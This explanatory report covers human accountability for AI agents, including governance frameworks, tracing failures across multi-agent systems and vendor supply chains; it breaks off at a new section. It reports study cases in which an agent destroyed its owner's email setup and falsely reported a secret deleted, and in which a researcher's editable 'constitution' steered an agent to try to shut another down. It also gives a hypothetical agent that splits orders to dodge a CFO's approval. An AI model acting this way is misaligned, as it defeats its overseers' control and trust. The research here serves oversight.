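# Human accountability for AI agents: automation bias, multi-agent systems and third-party tools

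## What agent deployments are and what accountability means

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. A chatbot can tell a customer how to get a refund, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the returns policy and send the money. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and handle internal IT requests. They often run several agents together, and often buy the agents, or the models and platforms they are built on, from someone else.

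When an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file, somebody has to explain how that happened and take the consequences. It can be hard to work out who, because the software chooses many of its own steps, several companies may have supplied parts of it, and the employee who approved the action may have approved a few hundred others that day. Governments and industry bodies have responded by insisting, in their guidance, that a person stays accountable. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Jasmin Lau, Singapore's Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, told Parliament on 4 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

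### The parts of an agent

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and lists some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps as common features. The law firm Mallesons counts coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, agents that operate a desktop or browser, and agents on business platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce, but says many companies' customer service "agents" look more like assistants. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) classifies even a complicated-looking system as automation if someone has fixed every step in advance.

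In a retailer's refund agent, for example, a model, usually a large language model, reads the customer's message and works out what to do next. Plain-language instructions give the model a role and rules. The agent's memory holds earlier exchanges with the customer, or the returns policy. Developers usually train the model to reason and plan, so it can output a series of steps, such as finding the order, checking the date, looking at the photo of the damage and paying the refund. Tools connect the model to the order database, the email system and the payment service so that it can carry out those steps. Without tools, it could only produce text. Protocols, which are standard formats such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, let agents exchange messages with tools and with one another.

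Two more parts, controls and logs, are there for safety. The controls are access controls, which set what the agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which screen its behaviour before, during or after it acts; and human approvals, which make it stop until a person agrees. Logs record the agent's actions, decisions and exchanges, and people need them to reconstruct a mistake later.

An instruction never to refund more than $200 is text in the agent's prompt, which the model may fail to follow. A payment service that rejects any larger refund from the agent is a control, and it works whatever the model generates. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA says deployers should enforce human approval at the system level where they can, because a model may "forget" a rule in its prompt or somebody may find a way round it.

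### Several agents at once

One agent can also serve as a tool for another. Some systems create sub-agents on their own to handle part of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies. Deployers split work between agents so that each can specialise or so that several can work in parallel. Splitting the work also lets them give each agent narrower permissions than a single agent would need to do it all.

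IMDA describes three simple patterns. In a sequential system, the agents work one after another, each taking the previous one's output as its input. This suits paying suppliers, where one agent reads the invoice, the next matches it to the purchase order, and a third schedules the payment. In a supervisor system, one agent coordinates specialist agents and calls them as needed. If a customer complains that a parcel came late and the bill is wrong, the supervising agent calls a delivery agent and a billing agent, then writes one reply. In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand over to each other when needed. If a retailer's online sales fell overnight, agents might check prices, stock and website errors at once, and the one that finds failed payments might pass the job to an agent that handles the payment system.

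IMDA suggests sequential designs for well-defined tasks and swarms for open-ended ones, and accepts that a task may need a mixture. The choice affects where a person could step in. A sequential design, such as an invoice line, has obvious stopping points between agents, and a design with a supervisor has at least one point that requests pass through. A swarm has neither unless somebody builds one in. The World Economic Forum deals with this by treating a group of cooperating agents as one system for authorisation, even if the agents in it change.

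### Action-space, autonomy and the human's part

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. The World Economic Forum uses "authority" to mean roughly the same thing, including any power to make binding commitments for the organisation. An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to pursue a goal.

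An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary separately, which IMDA illustrates with a software engineering agent. If the agent can search and read any file but change none, and decides for itself where to look, it has a good deal of autonomy in a small action-space. If it can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step, it has a larger action-space and little autonomy. An agent that independently writes, tests and releases code has plenty of both. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a failure would be, while autonomy affects how likely one is. Scope is hard to specify for agents that operate a whole computer, because they can do almost anything a person could do with a screen and keyboard, and nobody can list all of those actions in advance.

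An agent's autonomy depends partly on how much a person takes part. IMDA distinguishes four levels, illustrated here with the refund agent.

| Level | When a person must approve | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | A clerk approves each lookup, email and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or paying; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves every refund |
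| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | A clerk approves refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though audits may follow | A clerk reads a sample of last week's refunds |

The second and third rows differ only in the threshold. A manager who raises it from zero to $200 moves the agent up a level without changing the software, and may not think of this as a decision about autonomy.

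Two older terms classify oversight differently from this scale. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. An addendum on agents to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires government agencies to keep one or the other. Reviewing a sample of an agent's work a week later would probably satisfy neither definition, although it fits IMDA's fourth level.

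A single agent can operate at several levels. In a case study for IMDA, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, describes how it sorted its own IT tickets by three questions: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no error rates. In the first group, the employee who asked for help confirms the agent's proposal. This shows whether the agent understood the request, but it is a weak check on access requests because the person confirming wants the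 access.

### Doing, causing, answering and being liable

People often don't distinguish between doing a task, causing an outcome, being accountable for it and being legally liable for it. Suppose the refund agent sends four hundred refunds to the wrong bank accounts over a weekend.

Under the Australian addendum, agents carry out responsibilities, and a human is accountable for the decisions that result.

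Several people and organisations can contribute to a single mistaken payment. A developer may have connected the payment tool to an old customer table. A manager may have raised the approval threshold on Friday to clear a backlog, and the model's supplier may have released an update that evening. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve payments, making it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

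In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, an audit office, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information. Consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. For the misdirected refunds, the actor might be the head of customer operations and the forum the company's audit committee, which can ask why the threshold moved and recommend replacing that person.

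Under this definition, good records alone do not make anyone accountable. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, because openness does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by any particular forum. A company can log everything its agent does without making anyone responsible for reading the logs or responding to what is in them. The Australian addendum can be criticized on the same grounds. It calls for agencies to assign accountability to a human and keep records that others can review and audit, but the criterion does not specify who will question that person.

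Finding the cause of a failure also does not settle who must answer for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who includes in accountability establishing facts, assigning causality, applying standards to the reasons given and having the capacity to sanction. This happens mostly after the event, whereas a reviewer who clicks "approve" acts before it and may have only a minor role in the inquiry that follows.

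Some of the confusion arises because "accountability" has more than one meaning. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a standard for judging how officials behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call someone to account. IMDA's chapter on making humans "meaningfully accountable" covers both allocating responsibilities and designing human oversight. Both are worth having, but an organisation could design oversight well and still not have settled who explains a failure to whom.

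An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but that does not make it an accountable actor in Bovens's sense. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a "proxy actor" and its stated reasons as an account that auditors can examine. The paper presents this as an auditing method, does not claim that the system is a moral agent, and acknowledges the dispute over whether a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its output. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not meet Bovens's last element, that the actor can face consequences. The World Economic Forum notes that agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any incentive from reputation. A company can switch an agent off or narrow its permissions, but that is closer to a repair than to a consequence the agent might have wanted to avoid.

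Legal liability concerns who must pay or face a penalty under the law. It overlaps with accountability because a court is one of Bovens's forums, but the liable party and the accountable party can differ. The retailer may owe four hundred customers their refunds and have a claim against a supplier, while the head of customer operations answers to the audit committee and owes the customers nothing personally. Agents cannot be liable either, because they cannot owe duties, enter contracts or be sued in their own name, as the law firm Thomsons points out. A legal working group convened by IMDA takes the same view and asks "where does the loss fall?" when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards.

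### The main guidance and its force

Most of the vocabulary and recommendations in this area come from four documents. None is a statute, and only the Australian addendum uses mandatory wording for its audience.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Audience | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | Version 1.0, 22 January 2026; version 1.5, 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Voluntary |
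| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US (two), Canada, New Zealand and the UK | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations |
| Agentic addendum to the AI technical standard | Australian Government | Undated | Australian government agencies | "Must" and "should" criteria |
| AI Agents in Action | World Economic Forum with Capgemini | May 2026 | Practitioners who pilot, evaluate and deploy agents | None |

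Singapore's framework has developed fastest. The digital ministry's launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises and stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable". Four months later, IMDA issued version 1.5, which incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies. It added coverage of risks that arise when agents interact, and advice to monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond.

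In May 2026, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework from "a voluntary code to enforceable standards" in high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) began its written reply by describing the framework as guidance. In August, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to deployers whose agents act without human review of each decision, and MDDI (2026) again began by pointing to the framework. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, although the framework is voluntary.

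On 7 October 2026 another minister, Tan Kiat How, said that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*). A week later IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) describes its four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The kit builds on the framework and does not replace it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

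The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies has changed less visibly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and modified the page in September. In October, five of the agencies published advice on the costs of heavy AI use, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* still referred readers to the May document for agents.

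The agencies are also the most cautious of the four issuers, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA, by contrast, uses payments as an ordinary example of a step that needs approval, so a finance department could follow Singapore's framework and break the agencies' rule with the same agent. The agencies' advice is not very consistent, since they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which agents confined to low-risk tasks should never take. They probably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

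Under the Australian addendum, agencies "must" assign human accountability, keep effective oversight and explain how the system reaches decisions, but only "should" set up a layer that coordinates the agents and govern what the agents remember. The World Economic Forum's playbook carries a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members. Its influence depends on whether companies find its template for authorising agents useful.

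AI companies influenced this material too. IMDA adapted its list of an agent's parts partly from Anthropic's engineering guide *Building Effective Agents*, and its three multi-agent patterns from Amazon Web Services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies consulted for the October starter kit.

### The problem

IMDA says in its summary that "Humans must remain accountable", but also that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". According to an opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch, an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day may genuinely review them, but one who oversees 10,000 cannot. Over an eight-hour day, 10,000 decisions leave less than three seconds for each. Reviewers who do have time may still approve decisions without checking them properly, because people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable before, which is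 known as automation bias. Humans can still be accountable without continuous oversight, since accountability in Bovens's sense comes largely after the fact and does not require the accountable person to have watched. A minister answers to parliament for decisions that officials took without the minister's knowledge, but can demand explanations from those officials, change their instructions and move them to other work. The person named as accountable for an agent may have no such powers over the agent, the colleagues who configured it or the vendor who supplied it, in which case the organisation has mostly decided in advance whom to blame.

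## How work shared among several agents obscures who is responsible

To answer for a failure, a person has to find out how it happened, which is harder when several agents shared the work. In the payment case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents share the work, and the company struggles to explain the outcome or show that it followed the rules. The agencies give few details, so an invented case follows.

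A company owes $8,000 to a supplier called Harlow. Harlow changed banks in March, and somebody in finance added the new account without deleting the old one. In June, the planning agent reads Harlow's invoice and divides the job into tasks. The retrieval agent looks up the purchase order and bank details, and returns the old account. The execution agent checks that the account number is valid and the amount is under its limit, then pays. Three weeks later, Harlow reports that it hasn't received the money.

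### How the cause of a wrong payment gets lost

Each agent did roughly what somebody had designed it to do. The planning agent never had the bank details. The retrieval agent had two records, no rule for choosing between them, and no indication that a payment depended on the choice. The execution agent had a valid account and a permitted amount. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a coordinating agent has nominal authority but can see little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the operation but lacks the wider context.

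The teams behind the agents can also each show that their own agent met its specification, for example when operations runs the planning agent, IT the retrieval agent and finance the execution agent. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that sharing responsibility across roles, teams and levels can dilute it until nobody can be identified as answerable. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* adds that multi-agent systems lack the chain of command that settles disputes over responsibility in a human organisation. This is a little overstated, because the company still has managers above all three teams. But the lowest manager with authority over all three may be the chief executive, who probably doesn't know about the individual agents.

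There may also be agents that nobody knew about. The retrieval agent could have started a sub-agent to search the supplier database, and that sub-agent could have picked the old account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see sub-agents, secondary tasks or long delegation chains. Tools may also run outside the system that monitors the agents, so the database search might leave no trace in the company's records. An investigator would then see only that "retrieval" returned an account number.

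Even complete records can be hard to use. Agents generate long reasoning and carry a lot of context, so their logs are bulky, and the agencies say much of the content may be repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. When each agent keeps its own log, someone has to match the entries up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that with several agents, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards. It calls attribution for a single agent a straightforward matter of record keeping, which seems too optimistic. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers one agent that takes a harmful action after 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls, and concludes that responsibility is hard to assign even then, because the developer, the operator who configured the agent and the user who gave it the task all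 contributed. The survey also warns that attackers can spread an attack across these parties to make it harder to trace.

With ordinary payment software, an investigator could reproduce the mistake by rerunning Harlow's invoice. Agents may act differently on an identical prompt, because the model's output is partly random and its context and the data around it change. If the company reruns the invoice twenty times and the retrieval agent returns the new account in seventeen of them, the company learns that the fault is intermittent, but not why it occurred in June. If finance has since deleted the old account, the fault may not recur at all.

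The execution agent also received no sign that the account number was wrong. In another of the agencies' scenarios, partial failures cause some agents to hallucinate outputs, which later agents accept as true. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, traces a similar error through a hypothetical manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A procurement agent then places rush orders for materials, a production agent books overtime and reassigns workers, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. The company has committed millions by the time its managers notice.

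An investigator who starts from the trucks has to work back through agents that each acted reasonably on what they received. What the investigator should look for is also debatable. The forecasting agent misread the chart, but a human buyer might have asked why demand had risen tenfold, and somebody chose to connect the agents without a check for such a jump.

### What a failure rate leaves out

As an illustration, suppose a payment goes through several steps, each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. With three steps, the chance of a correct result is 0.98³, or about 94%. With ten steps, it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18 payments in every hundred would go wrong, although every step looks reliable when tested alone.

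Now suppose the finance director knows that 6% of payments fail in a three-step system. That total doesn't show which agents cause the failures. Three agents that are each right 98% of the time would produce it, and every team would then have some work to do. Two agents that are right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 94.3% of the time would also produce it, but nearly all the failures would come from the third agent.

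Measuring each step separately would help with this, but it would still not explain what happened to Harlow's payment. In the ten-step system, once a payment has failed, the chance that any particular step went wrong is 0.02 divided by 0.183, or about 11%. A director who had to name a step without reading the logs would be wrong about nine times in ten. The cause may instead be a human decision, which has no error rate. Somebody left the old account in the database, and somebody else decided that the retrieval agent needed no rule about duplicates.

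Independence is also a poor assumption, because agents often run on the same model and may fail on the same inputs. If each of ten steps handles 98% of invoices correctly, the system gets 98% of payments right when all the steps fail on the same invoices, but only 80% when their errors never coincide. The accuracy of each step is therefore not enough to judge the whole system.

When agents in a chain make errors on the same cases, fewer cases go wrong overall, but checks by one agent on another can become almost useless. Suppose the company adds an agent to check bank details, and it misses 2% of wrong accounts. If its misses are independent of the retrieval agent's errors, one payment in 2,500 (0.04%) goes to a wrong account. If both agents run on the same model and fail on the same records, the rate stays near 2%, and the log records that two agents agreed. Reid and colleagues describe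 a hypothetical fraud system in which five agents built from one model all miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Errors that pass from one agent to the next also break the assumption. A step that is right 98% of the time when its input is correct may be wrong almost every time when its input is wrong. This does not change the total, since the payment had already failed, but it fills the log with mistakes caused by an earlier one. Reid and colleagues conclude that deployers have to test the whole system, not just each agent separately.

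### What six agents did in two weeks

The payment, factory and fraud cases are hypothetical, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested real agents in a laboratory. In *Agents of Chaos*, they describe running six agents on OpenClaw for two weeks and inviting twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, permanent file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. They shared chat servers with their owners, researchers and one another.

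The paper reports eleven case studies and does not estimate how often such failures occur. The agents could use tools without restriction and in some cases had administrator rights, so the results show what can happen in a loosely controlled deployment but provide little evidence about a well-controlled one.

In one case involving a single agent, Ash, a researcher who was not its owner emailed it a fictional password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher agreed to a more drastic option, Ash wiped the owner's local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault, and list the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework and the provider of the model. An investigator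 who relied on Ash's report would also have been misled about whether the message had been deleted.

In another case, which involved several agents, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to make another agent, Flux, shut down by emailing it. Ash also sent the link to a third agent without being told to. If that agent had followed the rules too, its owner might have seen it misbehave for no apparent reason, because the instructions were in a stranger's document and had come through a familiar agent.

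In another experiment, a researcher who had no authority over the agents Ash and Flux told them to reply to each other's messages. They kept going for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), and produced an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a background job to keep checking for new messages. The owner paid for the computing, although the researcher had started the exchange.

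The agents sometimes caught each other's mistakes. After an agent named Mira moved a file at a researcher's request, another, Doug, flagged the request as likely manipulation, and their exchange led to a more cautious policy. In a different test, both agents rejected a false message saying that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. But they checked by asking the chat account that the message said was stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further support.

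Shapira and colleagues could explain these incidents partly because the people who set them off took part in the study and could describe what they had done. A company would have to work backwards from the missing email setup or the nine-day conversation.

### The risks that IMDA and the Gradient Institute list

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added a list of multi-agent risks that draws on the Gradient Institute's report. IMDA says researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of single agents. The table combines the two lists because they overlap. The Gradient Institute's term "deficient theory of mind" means an agent's failure to account for what other agents know, want or are about to do.

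| Risk and source | How it arises | Observed or conjectured | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sprawl (IMDA) | Teams create agents without central management | Conjectured; IMDA gives no cases | Nobody may know whose agent acted |
| Miscoordination (IMDA); communication failure (Gradient) | Agents interpret a request or a word differently | Observed in test systems; the business examples are hypothetical | The fault lies between two agents, and each team can defend its own |
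| Deficient theory of mind (Gradient) | Agents act without allowing for one another | Observed in the laboratory; the business example is hypothetical | Two sensible decisions do harm only in combination |
| Conflict (IMDA); mixed motives (Gradient) | Agents pursue competing targets | Conjectured, from hypothetical examples | The cause lies with whoever set the targets |
| Collusion (IMDA) | Different companies' pricing agents settle on higher prices | Studied in pricing algorithms; an open question for language-model agents | Investigators find no instruction to collude |
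| Emergent behaviour (IMDA) | Interaction produces behaviour that separate tests miss | Observed in the laboratory, as in the nine-day conversation | There may be no single faulty step |
| Cascading failure (Gradient) | Later agents build on an early mistake | Researchers have observed such mistakes in single models; the factory cascade is hypothetical | The damage appears far from its cause |
| Monoculture collapse (Gradient) | Agents on similar models fail together | Partly observed, in experiments on debates between models | Agreement looks like an independent check |
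| Conformity bias (Gradient) | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Observed in one laboratory case; the business example is hypothetical | The record shows a consensus and hides who started it |

There is better evidence for miscoordination than for most of the other problems. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks. In Shapira and colleagues' own study, the agent Flux treated its own chat messages as though a second copy of itself had sent them, and for about six minutes it posted its source code to compare the two. Reid and colleagues imagine a more serious misunderstanding, in which an agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A public relations agent takes this to mean repaired and announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes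 a second blackout. Each message was reasonable by the standards of the agent that sent it, so responsibility probably falls on whoever connected the two agents without defining the term.

Reid and colleagues use an example of mixed motives to show how agents can make an accountable person irrelevant. A retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in inventory. The cash agent starts to require the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The CFO formally controls large orders but never sees one. Nobody told the stock agent to avoid the CFO, and every purchase is within its permissions.

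The example is hypothetical, as is IMDA's version, in which a support agent offers refunds and a revenue protection agent blocks them. But companies commonly give targets like these to separate departments, whose human managers would normally notice the conflict and argue about it.

Unlike the other risks, sprawl can cause problems even when the agents never interact. Departments tend to automate their work independently, so a company can accumulate agents without anyone having a full list of them. When one of these agents deletes a file, investigators may struggle to find out who owns the agent. IMDA also mentions difficulty in tracing where agents came from and in making old and new ones work together, but gives no figures on how common any of these problems are. The usual remedy is a register of agents, which a later section covers.

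### Tests of finding the agent at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested how well people and language models can trace a failure through a log. They collected 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. It supplied 58 of the logs, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026).

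For each log of a failed run, three experts had to name the responsible agent and the step at which it made the "decisive error", which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, and disagreed on some of those until they discussed them. They had complete logs and no stake in the result, whereas a company's investigators may have partial logs and colleagues who would prefer that another team be at fault.

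The models did much worse. Zhang and colleagues had them read a log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve it to narrow the search. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One's logs, they named the right step at most 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing at random. A random guess among Magentic-One's five agents would be right 20% of the time.

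The models in that test included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are now old. Current models would probably score higher, but the question would still be ambiguous. In Harlow's case, correcting the retrieval agent's choice would have saved the payment, and so would checking the account against the one printed on the invoice just before the money left. Under the earliest-error rule, retrieval is to blame. A finance manager might reasonably say that the last check before a payment matters most, and blame execution. Zhang and colleagues' rule is a convention, sensible for debugging, that they adopted because they needed some way to score the answers.

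Researchers have since tried to improve the tests in two ways. One is to create the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a dataset called Who&When Pro, whose creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with labels based on the inserted errors rather than an expert's judgement. But an error planted in an otherwise successful run is a simpler problem than Harlow's payment, to which at least two people and two agents contributed.

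The other approach is to accept that a failure can have more than one explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a set of expert-labelled failures and a scoring method that allows several valid attributions. It also questions the reliability of datasets built entirely by automated means. If qualified people can defensibly blame different steps, anyone who writes an incident report naming only one has made a choice, and the people responsible for the other steps benefit from it.

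*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports accuracy for agents and steps separately, along with a looser measure that accepts a nearby step. None of these measures covers the people who wrote an agent's instructions, set its permissions or left an old account in a database. Even if a method correctly found that the retrieval agent erred at step four, someone would still have to decide who is responsible for that agent.

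### When splitting the work makes it easier to trace

Dividing a task among agents can also make failures easier to trace, because each agent has narrower permissions. IMDA advises users of OpenClaw to run several narrow agents instead of a single all-powerful one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating agents by function, with strict boundaries and controls where one agent hands over to another.

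This would help with Harlow's payment. If only the execution agent can send money, the company knows immediately which agent paid. If the retrieval agent can read supplier records but not edit them, it cannot have changed the bank details. A single agent with access to everything could have done either. A handover between agents also produces a message that an investigator can read. Inside one agent, a mistake might appear only in a long passage of reasoning, and Reid and colleagues share the doubts about whether such text accurately reflects how the agent reached its decision.

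The benefit depends on how the company builds the system. Software outside the model has to enforce the permissions, as with the refund agent's $200 limit. Each agent needs its own identity, or the payment log will show only that "the system" paid. Each handover message has to include details that can be checked, such as which supplier record the account number came from and when someone last changed it. Any delegation between agents has to leave a record, and the agencies recommend banning unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. These conditions are fairly easy to meet in a fixed sequence like the payment process, but harder in a swarm, where agents may share memory and hand work over in an order nobody planned.

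Even then, permissions only narrow down which agent could have taken an action. They work well for tracing a payment that no agent should have been able to make, but help much less when a permitted payment was based on bad information, because a retrieval agent with no access to money can still cause $8,000 to go to the wrong account. The additional handovers can also introduce errors. If the ten-step process above had nine handovers, and each independently introduced an error 1% of the time, the share of correct results would fall from 82% to about 75%.

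Reid and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a particular design is traceable in practice. The deployer plants one wrong figure in an isolated copy of the system, lets the agents act on it, and shows the resulting plans to the manager who would normally deal with them. The deployer measures how long the manager takes to trace the problem back to the figure. A real error would probably take longer to trace, because a manager in a test already suspects that something is wrong, whereas Harlow's payment looked normal for three weeks.

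## What changes when the agent or its tools come from a vendor

A company that built its own payment agents can read their instructions and logs to find out why Harlow's money went to the old account. If it bought the retrieval agent, it may have to ask the vendor for that agent's instructions and logs, and the vendor may have changed the agent since June. The company still has to explain the payment to Harlow and to its own auditors. IMDA lists reliance on an outside provider as a factor that makes failure more likely.

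### The supply chain

Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent instead of building it. IMDA's framework lists six roles. The model developer trains the language model. The platform provider sells software for building and running agents, and the system provider uses it to make the refund agent. Tooling providers supply connections to outside services such as parcel tracking and payments. The retailer is the deployer, and its clerks and customers are the end users. A company can hold more than one role. For example, a retailer that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

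IMDA names these roles without setting out what each party can see, change or promise. The table describes a typical arrangement, but contracts vary a lot.

| Role | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text that passes through the model, but often not what the agent does next | The model's behaviour, and how long a version stays available | Little about accuracy; sometimes cover for intellectual property claims |
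| Platform provider | Activity on its own platform | Which models are available, default approvals, logging features | Compliance with data security standards |
| System provider | The agent's design, and its activity if the provider hosts it | Instructions, choice of tools, updates | The features in the contract, with a cap on liability |
| Tooling provider | Requests that reach its tool | What the tool does, and the description the agent reads | Often only its own standard terms |
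| Deployer (the retailer) | Its own data, settings and results | Permissions, approval thresholds, whether to use the agent at all | Refunds under its returns policy |
| End user | The conversation and its outcome | The request | To follow the terms of use |

In some products, one company fills most of these roles. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that OpenAI controls both the model in its ChatGPT Agent and the software around it, and can see how people use it. The roles are split among more companies in HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and selects the model automatically, while the customer sets up the agent. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. None of the companies has much control over what happens in external tools.

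The retailer therefore cannot fully observe the agent it bought or control updates to it, and its contract may not cover the loss when something goes wrong.

### What a buyer can find out

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries. Agents sold to businesses had the largest share of missing safety entries, at 66% (69 of 104), compared with 44% for chat agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders.

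Developers often publish more about the model than about the agent built on it. Lead author Leon Staufer explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that information about the model isn't enough, because the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also affect its safety. A model may do well in tests of harmful requests and still refund the wrong customer when someone connects it to an old database. Only four of the 30 agents in the study had a system card (a developer's report on capabilities and safety) for the agent itself.

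The researchers used public documents and did not test the agents. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. An empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test, and a vendor may well show a large customer more under a confidentiality agreement. The figures therefore mainly measure what a buyer can check before negotiating.

Trying out the product may not show the buyer how the agent will operate once it is live. On many business platforms, a person guides the agent during set-up, but the live agent may start by itself whenever an email arrives or a record changes. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

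After the purchase, the retailer may still struggle to see what the agent is doing. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. They found no documented way to stop four autonomous agents, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once, so a retailer that noticed wrong refunds might have to shut down its delivery and billing agents as well.

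The Australian Government addendum says agencies should monitor the whole system, including third-party agents and tools. An agency can do this only as far as the vendor lets it, and the addendum does not address what to do if the vendor refuses.

### Updates the buyer does not control

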